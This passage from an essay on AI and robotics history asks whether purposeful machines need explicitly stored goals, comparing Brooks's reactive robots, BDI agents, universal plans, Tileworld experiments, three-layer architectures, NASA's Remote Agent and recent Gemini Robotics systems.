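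A stronger objection to implicit goals is that the definition used so far also covers a marble in a bowl. The marble reaches the bottom from any starting point and returns there if nudged, so it has purposive competence and an implicit goal. Dennett could answer that crediting the marble with a desire adds nothing, since gravity and the shape of the bowl already predict where it will go. Calling a light switch cooperative is uninformative for the same reason. This makes the difference between Herbert and the marble one of degree. Herbert copes with more kinds of disturbance and responds to them in more ways, but there is no obvious point at which reliably reaching an end state becomes pursuing a goal.

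The difference between machines with and without explicit goals is sharper. Making the marble settle somewhere else requires reshaping or tilting the bowl, whereas a thermostat has a dial. If a machine has a separate token for its goal that other parts read, an engineer can change the token in one place and predict what will follow, or remove it and see what stops working. The results don't depend on how anyone describes the machine.

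Müller doubts that even BDI systems have representations. He argues that instead of saying a BDI agent forms an intention, people should say that something they call a "plan" has acquired a property they call "activated". Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, reports a related warning from Agre about "inscription errors", in which people write their own vocabulary into a machine and then think they have discovered it there.

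The warning is a good one, but it applies only to the tokens' names. If a programmer replaces holding(can7) with g0042 everywhere in the can robot's program, the robot behaves just as before. If the programmer instead deletes the token from the stack while the robot is driving to the desk, the robot has nothing left to make it grasp the can. The robot's behavior therefore depends on the token but not on its English name, which only helps the programmer.

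Finding such a token may still require some idea of what it is for. Nobody would pick out Herbert's fingers from its many sensors without asking what makes the robot turn for home. Neuroscientists have a similar problem. *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* addresses the argument that researchers cannot identify which neural signals are representations without first assigning them content. The reply concedes that researchers have to look for signals that vary with something in the experiment, such as a stimulus or behavior. In a robot, researchers can at least test their guess about which signal is the token by cutting a wire.

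### Central control or represented goals?

Müller bases his reading of Brooks on his doubts about BDI systems. He argues that a token inside a computer represents something for the programmers but not for the machine. This is as true of traditional AI programs as of Brooks's robots, so neither has more representation than the other. He concludes that Brooks rejected central control rather than representation. Central control here means the idea of an agent sitting inside the machine and working on the representations.

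Much of what Brooks wrote fits this reading. In the abstract of his best-known paper, published in 1991, he objects to dividing a robot into units that must communicate through representations, and says that in his design everything is both central and peripheral.

The reading fits goals less well, because Brooks denied represented goals as well as central control. Toto has a represented destination but no central controller, which is a reason to treat the two denials separately. Even if Müller is right that nothing in these machines represents anything *for the machine*, an engineer can redirect Toto by exciting one node and cannot do anything comparable with Herbert.

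### How much of this is about words

Part of the dispute over whether these robots use symbols is verbal, because it makes no difference to what either side expects the robots to do. Suppose someone hands Herbert a paper cup, takes it away again and then blocks the route home. Brooks would expect the same behavior as Vera and Simon at every step, and both sides could explain it with the same wiring diagram. They would disagree about whether to call the numbers on the wires symbols. Most of the argument over whether Pengi's entries for bees are representations is verbal in the same way.

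The claim that purposeful action requires a represented goal depends on what counts as representing a goal. If any set of rules that reliably brings cans home counts, the claim is true by definition. If the goal must be a separate state that other parts of the machine read, the claim could be false, and Herbert is some evidence against it.

Dennett and Fodor could agree on everything inside the chess program and still disagree about whether it wants to bring its queen out. Their disagreement is partly about how to use the word "want", but it is also about what makes a psychological explanation good, which more facts about the program would not settle. Dretske asks whether a state's meaning explains what the machine itself does or only what its designer did. That is not a question about word use, but an engineer who wants the cans delivered to the kitchen by tomorrow can leave it open. The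 engineer does need to know whether the robot contains something like Toto's node, because without one they would have to go through the rules door by door.

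## Which tasks defeat an agent that stores no goals, and which defeat one that does

Rewriting Herbert's rules door by door would change where it delivers its cans but leave most of the weaknesses Connell described in his own report. Herbert could get stuck in loops or in local minima, places where every small move looks worse than staying put even though a way out exists. It would never explore some rooms, it could take a roundabout route home, and it could not plan a detour without a map. Its behaviors also signaled to one another through their effects on the world, and other activities could mimic those signals.

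Much of this follows from Herbert's three-second limit on memory. Half a minute after turning left at a door, Herbert has no record of having been there, so if its rules lead it around a block of offices once, they can lead it around again. The mimicry instead comes from how the arm is triggered. The arm starts searching when the wheels stop, so if the robot got wedged against a chair, the arm would presumably search for a can that wasn't there.

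A stored goal would fix little of this. Even with a register that held "can at home" for the whole trip, Herbert could circle the same offices all afternoon. To avoid that, it would need a record of where it had been, like the one in Toto's map. To prevent the arm's false starts, it would need a wire from the can finder to the arm, which Connell deliberately left out. A robot without stored goals may therefore fail because it lacks a map, a memory or a wire, rather than because it lacks a goal.

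### Tasks that the senses cannot settle

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) tried to identify in general where robots like Brooks's would fail. He was responding to the suggestion that 97 percent of human activity happens without concepts. He uses "concept" to mean, roughly, the ability to recognize a property that several things share and to consider whether other things might have it too.

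Kirsh concedes that some activities do not require thinking ahead. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can choose a piece by looking at the gap and try it to see whether it fits, and a piece that fits never has to come out again. Kirsh calls such activity situation-determined. An agent can act this way when it can perceive enough cues from where it stands and no move that looks good now leads to a trap later.

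He lists five kinds of activity that fall outside this condition. Some involve other agents, whose behavior one has to predict. Some respond to things beyond the senses, as when people take precautions. Some, such as following a recipe or taking advice, require seeing the situation from another viewpoint. Some require problem solving, such as working out how much paper to use to wrap a package. Creative activities, including much of language, don't depend on any present stimulus. Making tea for guests combines both types of activity, since sight and touch can guide the pouring and stirring, but somebody first has to work out how many cups to put out and whether the loaded tray can be carried to the parlor without an accident.

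Most of these examples show a need for knowledge more than for goals, since a robot that lays out the right number of cups needs a fact about the guests. Kirsh comes closer to showing a need for stored goals with his example of a household robot making a midnight snack. A robot on Brooks's lines would follow what Kirsh calls the refrigerator model of desire. It would open the door and choose according to the contents and its current hunger and thirst. Kirsh thinks this model fails once taste, comfort, diet and the prospect of a better meal later all matter, because no simple ranking covers them. The robot would have to weigh its desires, which requires them to be separate items that it can combine and compare.

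He also argues that a robot that responds to failure only by trying a simpler behavior will soon run out of things to try, because failures that look the same can need different repairs. A radio repairer who has tried the usual fixes starts to reason about what could be causing the fault.

The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio (1994), in *Doing Without Representing?*, called the difficult tasks "representation-hungry". A task is representation-hungry if the agent has to deal with things that are absent, nonexistent or merely possible, or has to respond to a property that has no common physical appearance. A can behind a filing cabinet is absent in this sense. If the robot must collect only visitors' cans, it has to respond to ownership, although a visitor's can looks like any other.

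Some philosophers reply that an absent thing can influence an agent through traces of earlier contact with it, and that nobody has shown that every such trace is a representation. Herbert partly supports this reply, because the spread of its fingers preserves the effect of a grasp until the robot gets home. But an engineer still has to build something that preserves the trace, and the position of Herbert's fingers can preserve very little about what happened earlier.

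The case for stored goals is much stronger when it rests on orders instead of absent objects. Suppose someone tells the robot "cans today" on Monday and "cups today" on Tuesday. An hour after each order, the robot comes to a desk with a can and a cup on it. Its sensors give the same readings on both days, but it should take the can on Monday and the cup on Tuesday. Something must therefore differ between the two days, either inside the robot or in its surroundings, such as a note on the wall that it can read. If the difference is inside the robot, a single wire set to 0 or 1 is enough, and even that wire is an explicit goal representation.

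The form of a robot's internal state starts to matter when the robot can be given many different orders. If it may have to take any of 50 kinds of object to any of 20 places, it has 1,000 possible errands. A designer could provide a separate switch for each errand, or two slots, one for the object and one for the place, with 70 possible entries in total. Kirsh's point about separate, combinable desires is persuasive for this robot, but Herbert didn't need them because it had only one errand.

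### An answer stored for every situation

If the errand is fixed, a designer can try to work out in advance what the robot should do in every situation. Marcel Schoppers proposed this in 1987 and called the result a universal plan. In his example, a baby wanders among toy blocks, knocking some over and moving others. The baby can ruin an ordinary plan at any moment, but a universal plan includes an action for whatever arrangement the baby leaves. His dissertation, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), explains how a program can construct such plans from a description of each action's effects.

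In the same year, Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected that the plans would be too large. He defines a universal plan as any function from the set of possible situations to the set of basic actions. If a robot has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and every combination of readings can occur, there are 2ⁿ situations to provide for. Even if the robot only has to decide whether or not to perform one action, the number of possible plans is 2 raised to the number of situations:

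```
Sensors    Situations      Possible plans
2          4               16
5          32              about 4 billion
50         about 10^15     2^(10^15), roughly
```

Ginsberg then counts the circuits that could carry out these plans. A gate with two inputs can be of 16 types, because it has four possible input combinations and must give a 0 or a 1 for each. Each gate input, and each of the a wires that trigger an action, can connect to any of the g gates or n sensors. The number of circuits with g gates is therefore at most

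```
16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)
```

Each plan needs its own circuit, so there must be at least as many circuits as plans. He concludes that the number of gates needed for a typical plan grows on the order of 2ⁿ. With 50 sensors and one action, setting the number of circuits equal to the number of plans gives about 12 trillion gates. Allowing slightly inaccurate movements doesn't help in general, because even a circuit that decides only whether to act has this problem.

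The count applies to typical functions, and the functions useful robots need may be far from typical. Ginsberg accepts this in principle but thinks Schoppers has to show that it is so. He offers the problem of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 9! = 362,880 possible situations. He adds that after the baby has moved the first block twice, a person is likely to try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. The best choice can depend on where the baby is and whose baby it is.

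Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, defended Pengi by replying that the same counting argument would make vision impossible, because an arbitrary function of the pixels in an image would also need an exponentially large circuit. Vision is possible because images have structure. To show that the fruitcake problem has structure too, he wrote a program called Blockhead, which copies whatever stack of blocks stands farthest to the right. His example has 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, and Blockhead's central circuit has 152 gates.

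Blockhead gets its information about the scene through a few visual markers, which the circuit can move from place to place. It copies a stack like this:

1. It puts a marker on the bottom block of the model stack and reads the letter there.
2. It finds a block with the same letter to use in the copy, and marks that one too.
3. It runs another marker up to the top of whatever is piled on this block, and moves the pile onto the table one block at a time.
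4. It adds the block to the copy, moves the first marker up to the next letter, and repeats the process until that marker is over empty space.

The circuit treats every pile of junk the same way, so its size does not grow with the enormous number of possible piles. A description that listed every block and what it rested on would distinguish all those piles, although none of the differences matter to the task.

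Blockhead shows that an agent can handle many situations without a large circuit. It is weaker evidence that an agent can do without stored state, because its markers record which letter it has reached and where the new stack is. Chapman gives state and structure as the two reasons the count does not apply to Pengi. The model stack also partly serves as a stored goal, though it is outside the program. If someone replaces it with a different stack, Blockhead builds something else.

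Schoppers (1989) defended universal plans on other grounds in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*. He argued that the robot uses more memory to store its reactions so that it can select one faster on average. He considered both extremes of this tradeoff undesirable but favored using more memory than Ginsberg would. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that mainly store the results of earlier planning. He had never objected to preparing for likely contingencies, so the serious disagreement was about covering every situation.

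Some years later, Jonsson and Bäckström settled part of that disagreement in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*. They proved that for some planning problems, no universal plan can be small, fast and complete at once. A plan is small and fast if its size and running time grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, and complete if it eventually reaches the goal from every starting state that has a solution. The proof relies on an unproved but widely believed assumption about computational complexity.

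The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the starting state. The puzzle is to make each of n variables true or false so that every clause in a list is true, where a clause is a statement such as "A or not B or C". Each action either sets a variable or marks a clause as satisfied once one of its variables has the right value. The goal is to have every possible clause marked, and clauses not in the puzzle start out marked. A small, fast and complete universal plan would therefore give a quick way to solve every such puzzle with n variables, and such a method is very unlikely to exist. The difficulty is in choosing the right values, since the solutions are not especially long.

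The obstacle disappears if the mechanism is allowed to be either large or slow. A gigantic table can supply the right action quickly, and a small planner can find it slowly by recomputing the shortest plan before every step. Jonsson and Bäckström stress that their result covers any mechanism that is both small and fast, so storing a goal is not enough for a BDI agent to overcome the obstacle. The agent needs more time to compute, or an environment where the hard cases don't occur.

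One of their examples also shows what can go wrong when an agent stores a goal but no plan. In a version with a can and a lamp, the robot's goal is to pick up the can. Whether the lamp is on or off, its planner produces a plan to flip the lamp's switch and then pick up the can. The plan would work if the robot followed it through, but a robot that replans after every action will switch the lamp on and off forever. It could avoid this by keeping its plan for one more step, or by using a planner that always finds the shortest plan, which is just to pick up the can.

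### A simulated animal with many needs

Kirsh's midnight snack argument suggests that an agent with many competing ends has to deliberate about them. For his 1993 doctoral thesis, Toby Tyrrell built a simulated world in which a small animal has to survive and breed, and this world is a good place to test the idea. Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* describes Tyrrell's experiments and reports new ones in the same world.

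The animal needs water and three forms of nutrition. It also has to escape cats and birds of prey, avoid cliffs and wandering herds, groom itself, get back to its den at night and find mates. It usually misperceives anything that isn't right next to it. Its score is the number of times it mates in its life.

Tyrrell compared five ways of choosing the animal's actions, and one of them, Maes's network, did particularly badly. Bryson notes that the network does not favor actions that satisfy a need directly, such as eating, over actions that only prepare for it. As a starting point for her own program, she wrote an animal that did nothing but pursue mates. On average it lived less than half a day and mated slightly more than twice, which already beat Tyrrell's best implementation of Maes's network. The network's poor result might partly reflect Tyrrell's implementation, but it suggests that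 explicit goals with adjustable strengths are not enough to make an agent good at balancing them.

Tyrrell got his best results by extending a network that Rosenblatt and Payton had designed for robots. All its parts run constantly, and each need raises or lowers the score of each action. The network chooses an action only after combining these effects, so it can pick a compromise that serves several needs at once.

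Bryson's program, Edmund, gives up most of these compromises. On each cycle it checks a short list of drives in order of priority, starting with escape from predators, and runs the first one whose trigger holds. Some drives, such as looking around for danger, then pause for a few cycles so that others can run. Each drive records which part of its plan it is carrying out. Edmund can therefore ignore food while courting, but a predator still interrupts it.

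These are the average numbers of matings per life, in Tyrrell's standard world and three variants:

| World | Edmund | Tyrrell's network | Edmund, scarce food | Tyrrell's network, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1 (altered perception) | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2 (less reliable navigation) | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3 (altered movement and energy costs) | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

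Edmund won in three of the four worlds, but its overall advantage was statistically significant only when food was scarce, not with the original food supply. Edmund was also a much simpler program, with 26 thresholds compared with 264 weights in Tyrrell's network.

The comparison favors Edmund in one respect, because Bryson developed it with Tyrrell's scores as a target, while his network ran as he had left it. Her first full version scored about 65 percent as well as his network. She then watched the animal step by step and fixed what was killing it, such as a habit of freezing when a cat was near. She also ran 4,400 trials with random settings for six thresholds and kept the best settings, which raised the average score by a quarter.

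Both programs coped with many conflicting ends without reasoning about them, which counts against Kirsh's claim, at least for an animal whose needs stay the same all its life. A household robot has to deal with new wishes, which the experiment didn't include. The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of stored goals, because the two programs differ in many ways. Bryson credits Edmund's success to its focus on one activity at a time, which made the program easier to design well. Edmund's record of the current activity resembles a BDI intention more than a stored desire.

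### When a stored intention gets in the way

A record of the current activity can go out of date. In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced the Tileworld, a simulated world for testing agents of the kind Bratman, Israel and Pollack had proposed. The agent moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear while it works, at rates the experimenter controls.

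David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler version in 1991, in which the agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. They compared *bold* agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* ones, which reconsidered after every step. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured each agent's score as a share of the points available. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time, and cautious agents when planning was quick and the world changed fast. Bold agents improved when given a rule to reconsider if their target hole disappeared.

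An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a trip to a hole takes ten one-second steps, and any hole that vanishes does so after the fifth. The bold agent plans once per trip, so it walks five useless steps if the hole vanishes. The cautious agent plans before every step, so it avoids those steps but makes nine extra plans on every completed trip.

| Time to make a plan | Cost of caution on a completed trip | Net saving from caution if the hole vanishes |
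|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 9 seconds | 1 second |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 4.6 seconds |

If planning takes a second, caution is worthwhile only when at least nine in ten holes vanish. If planning takes a tenth of a second, caution is worthwhile when more than about one in six vanish. A bold agent that can check almost instantly whether its hole is still there avoids the useless steps. Rao and Georgeff assumed such a quick check when they argued for storing intentions.

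The same trade-off applies to Brooks's robots. They are about as cautious as an agent can be, which works because their circuits choose so quickly. Fast change therefore defeats an agent with stored intentions only if it has no quick way to find out that they are obsolete. The Tileworld agents had few kinds of change to watch for, though, and in an office a designer may not know in advance which changes will matter.

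### When the library has no plan

A BDI agent can also have an up-to-date goal but no plan for achieving it. If furniture blocks both the corridor and the lobby, the can robot gives up on getting home, even if it could easily push the furniture aside.

*Planning in BDI agents* (Meneguzzi and de Silva, 2013) surveys systems that call on a planner in such cases. Designers had mostly left planners out because of the computing time planning takes. An agent with a planner can construct a new plan for its goal. It can also look for actions that would satisfy the condition of a plan it already has, and then follow that plan.

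For the can robot, an engineer might describe three more actions to the planner:

```
Action             Needs                       Makes true               Makes false
put_down(can7)     holding(can7)               hand_empty,              holding(can7)

on_floor(can7)
clear(corridor)    hand_empty                  open(corridor)           –
pick_up(can7)      hand_empty,                 holding(can7)            hand_empty,
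                   on_floor(can7)                                       on_floor(can7)
```

The simplest planner Meneguzzi and de Silva describe searches forward from the current state. It takes an action that is possible now, works out what would then be true, and repeats this from the resulting state until the goal holds. If it reaches a dead end or a state it has already visited, it goes back and tries another action.

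The robot is holding the can, so the only possible action is to put it down. It can then clear the corridor, which satisfies the condition of plan P4. If the planner's goal was just open(corridor), the plan ends there, and P4 drives the robot home without the can. If the goal was open(corridor) and holding(can7), the planner adds a third step, in which the robot picks the can up again. The subgoal on top of the robot's stack, at(home), does not mention the can, so the engineer has to make the planner account for the goals underneath as well.

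The planner needs a declarative goal because it has to test whether a sequence of actions would bring about the desired state. Meneguzzi and de Silva say that planning exploits the full potential of declarative goals. Some systems they survey instead use hierarchical planners, which break a task into smaller tasks by following recipes that people supply. These planners work well with procedural goals and usually find plans faster, but they can combine steps only in ways the recipes allow.

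A planner relies on descriptions of what the robot's actions do, so if the furniture turns out to be too heavy, the new plan will fail as well. Planning also takes time, which brings back the problem that the Tileworld experiments measured. It is probably best to keep prewritten plans for familiar situations and use the planner when none of them applies. Ginsberg similarly argued that a stored table of actions must sometimes give the instruction to call a planner.

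### What each kind of task requires

| Feature of the task | What the agent needs | Does it need a stored goal? |
|---|---|---|
| The cue disappears before the agent has finished acting on it | A record of the cue, or a lasting change in the world, such as a can in the gripper | No. A fact about the world can be enough, as when Squirt stored the direction of a noise |
| People change the task while the machine is running | Something that differs from one order to the next and lasts until the job is done | Yes, unless something outside the agent does the same work, as Blockhead's model stack does |
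| Several ends compete | A workable system of priorities or weights. Attending to one activity at a time may also help | Not for a fixed set of needs, as in Tyrrell's world. The experiments did not test new wishes |
| The world changes fast | Frequent checks that cost little | No, but a stored intention does no harm if the agent can cheaply detect that it is out of date |
| No prewritten response fits the situation | Time to plan, and a description of what each action does | Yes, if the agent uses a planner that searches for a way to reach a described state |

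## How engineers combined the two designs

A delivery robot has to dodge a person within a fraction of a second, which suits fast circuits, but it also has to remember for an hour where it is going, which suits stored goals. From about 1990, many engineers built both into one machine instead of choosing between them.

In *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), Erann Gat of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory traces the change partly to two small robots. Tooth, finished in 1989, searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. Rocky III did much the same outdoors a year later. Both ran dozens of trials without failing. This was a far better record than Herbert's, though Gat grants that Herbert had the harder job of finding cans with a laser. But giving Tooth or Rocky III a new task required rewriting its program.

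Other engineers had trouble changing subsumption robots. Gat quotes Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who found that upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low-level behavior could force them to redesign the whole controller.

### A controller, a sequencer and a planner

In his 1989 Yale thesis, James Firby first described the three-layer design that became standard. Three groups, led by Gat, Peter Bonasso and Jonathan Connell (who had built Herbert), soon built versions of it. The bottom layer is a controller made of fast behaviors, much like those in Brooks's robots. The middle layer, a sequencer, switches the behaviors on and off and supplies their settings. The top layer, a planner, does the slow computing. All three layers run at once.

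Gat sorts the layers by what they store. The controller should store very little, and only briefly. The sequencer can store facts about the past, such as which doors the robot has already tried, and only the planner makes predictions. Shakey-style robots had problems when their stored plans no longer matched the world. But a robot that stores nothing has to rely on its current sensor readings, and sonar pulses can glance off a smooth wall, leaving it undetected. The robot would do better if it remembered that the wall was there a moment ago.

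Gat allows the behaviors in the controller to fail, as long as they detect their own failures so that the sequencer can try something else.

A sequencer has a lot in common with a BDI interpreter, and Gat names Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System as one language for writing it. Another is Firby's Reactive Action Packages, or RAPs. Bonasso, Firby and colleagues (1997), in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, use RAPs in a three-layer system called 3T. One of their examples is a package for docking with a spacecraft, which in plain words goes like this:

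```
attach to site S
  done when:                      docked at S
  if the hull contains iron:      approach S, attach by magnet
  if it does not:                 approach S, attach by gripper
```

The "done when" line stores a state to bring about. Many BDI systems leave the programmer to add a test for success, but here the test is part of the package. The goals in 3T are spread over all three layers:

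| Layer | What it stores about the goal | How long it keeps it | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | A target or direction for the current movement | While the sequencer leaves the behavior on | Milliseconds |
| Sequencer | The end of the current task, such as being docked | Until the test for success is met, time runs out or the plan changes | Tenths of a second |
| Planner | The supervisor's goals and the order of the tasks | Until the robot has achieved them or the planner gives them up | Seconds to tens of seconds |

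In 3T, the planner passes its plan down to the sequencer. In Gat's ATLANTIS, the sequencer runs the robot and queries the planner as needed.

Some robots worked without 3T's planner. One, Chip, collected hundreds of pieces of trash over many trials and ran for several hours without difficulty. Its job resembled Herbert's, but its program recorded which parts of the floor it had cleaned and which pieces of trash it had seen but not yet picked up. Similar records would have helped Herbert explore the rooms it missed.

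### One fault, three layers

Bonasso and colleagues also simulated a robot that maintained a space station, and let users break things while it worked. For example, a user might disable the attachment point with the best access to an item the robot was due to repair.

The fault appears when the controller brings the robot to that point and tries to attach it. The sequencer then picks another attachment point from its list and switches on the behaviors that take the robot there. The repair is still on the planner's list, so no component has to work out again why the robot came. Because the detour takes extra time, the planner reschedules the tasks at later sites. Sometimes the new point also gives good access to the next item, in which case the planner deletes the move between the two.

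The sequencer's goal is for the robot to be attached, but for the planner attachment is only a means to another goal, so the robot can change its attachment point without changing that goal. After worse faults the planner drops the site, and after enough of them it abandons the day's plan and sends the robot back to its dock. A real 3T robot, which drove through an office building to an elevator, could also drop its goal and return to report failure if the hallway was blocked and the way round would take too long. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, this is roughly single-minded commitment with a deadline.

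The planner and the RAPs stayed essentially unchanged when the system moved from the simulator to a pair of real arms. Within a month, two people had the arms swapping station parts in response to the planner's commands.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space One

NASA tried a similar combination in space in May 1999. Controllers normally operate a spacecraft by sending it a detailed list of timed commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes a program on board the probe Deep Space One that instead received goals and worked out the commands itself. The program's stored mission profile held only two goals: to spend an hour a day determining the probe's orbit, and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

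The planner expanded these goals using a model of the spacecraft. Determining the orbit requires pictures of asteroids, so the planner got a list of asteroids to use from the navigation software. It then scheduled the pictures, along with the turns needed to point the camera. A program called the executive, which served as the sequencer, broke each task into commands. The executive treated a goal as a state to maintain for a set time. If a device was supposed to be on from noon until one and went off at half past twelve, the executive would turn it on again.

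A third program diagnosed faults by comparing the sensor readings with the model. It could suggest a repair, such as resetting a device, and if the repair worked, the plan continued. If no repair worked, the executive discarded the plan, put the spacecraft in a safe standby state and requested a new plan from the planner. Planning took 50 to 90 minutes, so this arrangement was useful only because the spacecraft could wait safely.

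JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes four faults that the engineers simulated:

| Simulated fault | Response |
|---|---|
| The camera would not switch off | Made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera was using |
| An electronics unit failed | Reactivated the unit |
| A sensor gave a false reading | Blamed the sensor and not the device it measured |
| A thruster would not fire | Switched to another set of thrusters |

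A real fault occurred on the second morning, when the ion engine was still running after Remote Agent should have shut it down. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that two processes in the executive had each stopped to wait for a signal from the other, which had never happened in thousands of runs on the ground. The goal and the plan were both in memory, but the process that should have acted on them had stopped, which shows that a stored goal contributes to purposeful behavior only while a process is using it.

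The team had met about 70 percent of its test objectives when it ended the run. In about ten hours overnight, it designed and tested a six-hour scenario to cover the rest. During that second run, a message about the engine's state went missing, so Remote Agent's record of the engine no longer matched the engine. Brooks distrusted stored models because of this danger, but here the mismatch did no harm, and the program met its remaining objectives.

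Remote Agent had control for a total of about a day and a half, and most of the faults were staged, so the experiment provides little evidence about long-term reliability. It provides better evidence about how to instruct a spacecraft, since the ground team, according to Nayak, would have needed days to come up with a new plan by the usual method.

### A vacuum cleaner with one job

The best-known commercial success of the behavior-based approach was the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that iRobot began selling in 2002 and that sold in the millions. Brooks had founded iRobot in 1990 with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had also worked on Tooth. The early Roombas had no map. They drove in spirals, followed walls, and set off at a new angle after bumping into something, and over enough passes they covered most of a room. The designers wanted the robot to clean the floor, but no part of the robot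 had to represent that goal.

Roombas worked in a far greater variety of rooms than any laboratory robot had, though their sales don't measure how well they cleaned. Such simple control was enough partly because the task never changed and a missed patch of carpet could wait for the next pass. Later models had to store more information. In 2015 iRobot introduced a Roomba that built a map, and in 2018 it introduced one that had to store which room its owner had sent it to.

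### What the two traditions came to share

Robots like these were part of a wider trend. In *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, Bryson reviews about fifteen years of work on behavior-based robots, layered robots, BDI systems, and two cognitive science programs, Soar and ACT-R. She finds that all of them moved toward the same features: modules that divide up the agent's abilities, an explicit way of ordering actions, and a process that monitors the surroundings while the agent is busy.

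The behavior-based robots had modules from the start, and engineers gradually added memory and ways to order the robots' behaviors. According to Bryson, Herbert's arm blocked the robot's view of the can it was reaching for, which would have made it start searching again, so its designers added a timer that held back the other behaviors while the arm worked. Polly, Ian Horswill's tour-giving robot at MIT, stored its current destination and whether it was in the middle of a tour.

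BDI systems already had ordered plans and were designed to react to events between steps. The laboratory that first developed the Procedural Reasoning System later focused on a much more modular design. Soar chose actions by matching a large set of rules, but when its developers began using it to control robots, they had to let programmers write out sequences of steps.

Brooks had already rejected combined systems in 1991, when he wrote that putting a reasoner on top of a reactive system suffered from the "horizon effect". The term comes from computer chess, where a program that looks only a few moves ahead may delay a loss until it falls just beyond those moves and treat it as avoided. In his view, the reactive part improved performance slightly but only postponed the point at which the reasoner's limits would show.

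The planner's limits showed when the Remote Agent team compressed a six-day test into two days. The gaps between activities disappeared, and the planner sometimes searched unproductively until it ran out of time. The team had to design the test around this weakness. A planner with such limits can still be useful if the rest of the machine can handle small faults and wait for a plan. The reactive layer can also make planning easier. Bryson quotes Chris Malcolm, who built an assembly robot at Edinburgh in the late 1980s and found that the planner could be much simpler when the behaviors handled uncertainty.

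The engineering record is evidence against Brooks's dismissal of hybrids, but it is more consistent with his doubts about putting a planner in charge. Bryson points out that several 3T projects used only the lower two layers, and suggests that the middle layer, which contains prewritten plans, should probably control the robot.

### Reasoning models above learned controllers

Robots of 2025 and 2026 are often divided in a similar way, although neural networks have replaced most of the handwritten parts. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) pairs two models. The upper model reasons about images and text, sets the steps and determines when each is finished. The lower one is a vision-language-action model, a network trained to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

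When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the upper model can look up the itinerary and the weather, then issue an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The lower model breaks this instruction into movements lasting a few seconds each. The upper model does the work of both the planner and the sequencer in 3T, and its goals are ordinary sentences instead of formulas.

The team tested the lower model with and without the upper one on eight long tasks, including sorting trash and putting a desk back as it had been. On its own, the lower model scored at most 44 percent for progress through the task, while the pair often scored close to 80 percent.

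The comparison measures the effect of knowledge and planning far more than the effect of having a stored goal. The lower model had the instruction as text in both conditions, and it also wrote down its own next steps. In another demonstration, a humanoid robot dropped a water bottle from its right hand near its left, and the lower model wrote that the next step was to pick it up with the left hand. The upper model is larger and better at planning, and it can search the web, which three of the eight tasks required.

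A second comparison supports this reading. The team kept the pair but replaced the specialized upper model with a general one, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Cause of failed subtasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash above | Specialized model above |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended the step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Movement failed | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Both versions had a goal and a model meant to pursue it, but one failed twice as often as the other. Better planning accounts for nearly three-quarters of the difference.

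The old problem of stale information came back too. The upper model has to judge from camera images whether a step is finished, and the Gemini Robotics Team found that models often take so long that the scene changes before they answer.

Google DeepMind (2026) released a successor in July 2026 that can plan tasks lasting several minutes and lets robots work as a team. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe it as a "high-level brain" that can pass control of movement to any suitable lower model. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) lists several similar systems from other laboratories, including one that puts a supervising program above whatever skills a robot already has. It also mentions tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which chose a robot's actions directly in some trials and worked with a trained controller in others. Astra still had difficulty with precise and fast-changing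 movements, so even a very capable reasoning model has not yet made the lower layer unnecessary.

### What the convergence is evidence for

Bryson calls the common trend convergent evolution and takes it as strong evidence that the shared features are useful. In biology, convergence is persuasive when the lineages are separate, as with the wings of birds and bats, but the robot builders were less independent. Gat based his sequencer on Firby's RAPs, and Bonasso's group started with Kaelbling's Gapps and later adopted RAPs too. Bryson also warns that a useless feature can spread because it belongs to a successful design.

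Bryson treats an architecture as a method of design, and thinks BDI systems may have become more popular than behavior-based ones because they are easier to program. *Modularity and Design in Reactive Intelligence* likewise recommends optimizing architectures as design tools. Gat's contest robot Alfred shows how much ease of programming can matter. In 1993 it was the only entrant to finish a competition to deliver coffee through a maze, and one person had written all the code specific to the contest in three days. Engineers would have good reason to prefer such a design even if one without stored goals could have produced the same behavior.

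Gat derives the three layers from the speeds of the algorithms that happened to work, and doesn't claim that the layers follow from any theory of intelligence. He notes that with a fast enough planner, or a slow enough world, the controller could contain the planner. The number of layers is therefore better evidence about computers and environments than about purpose.

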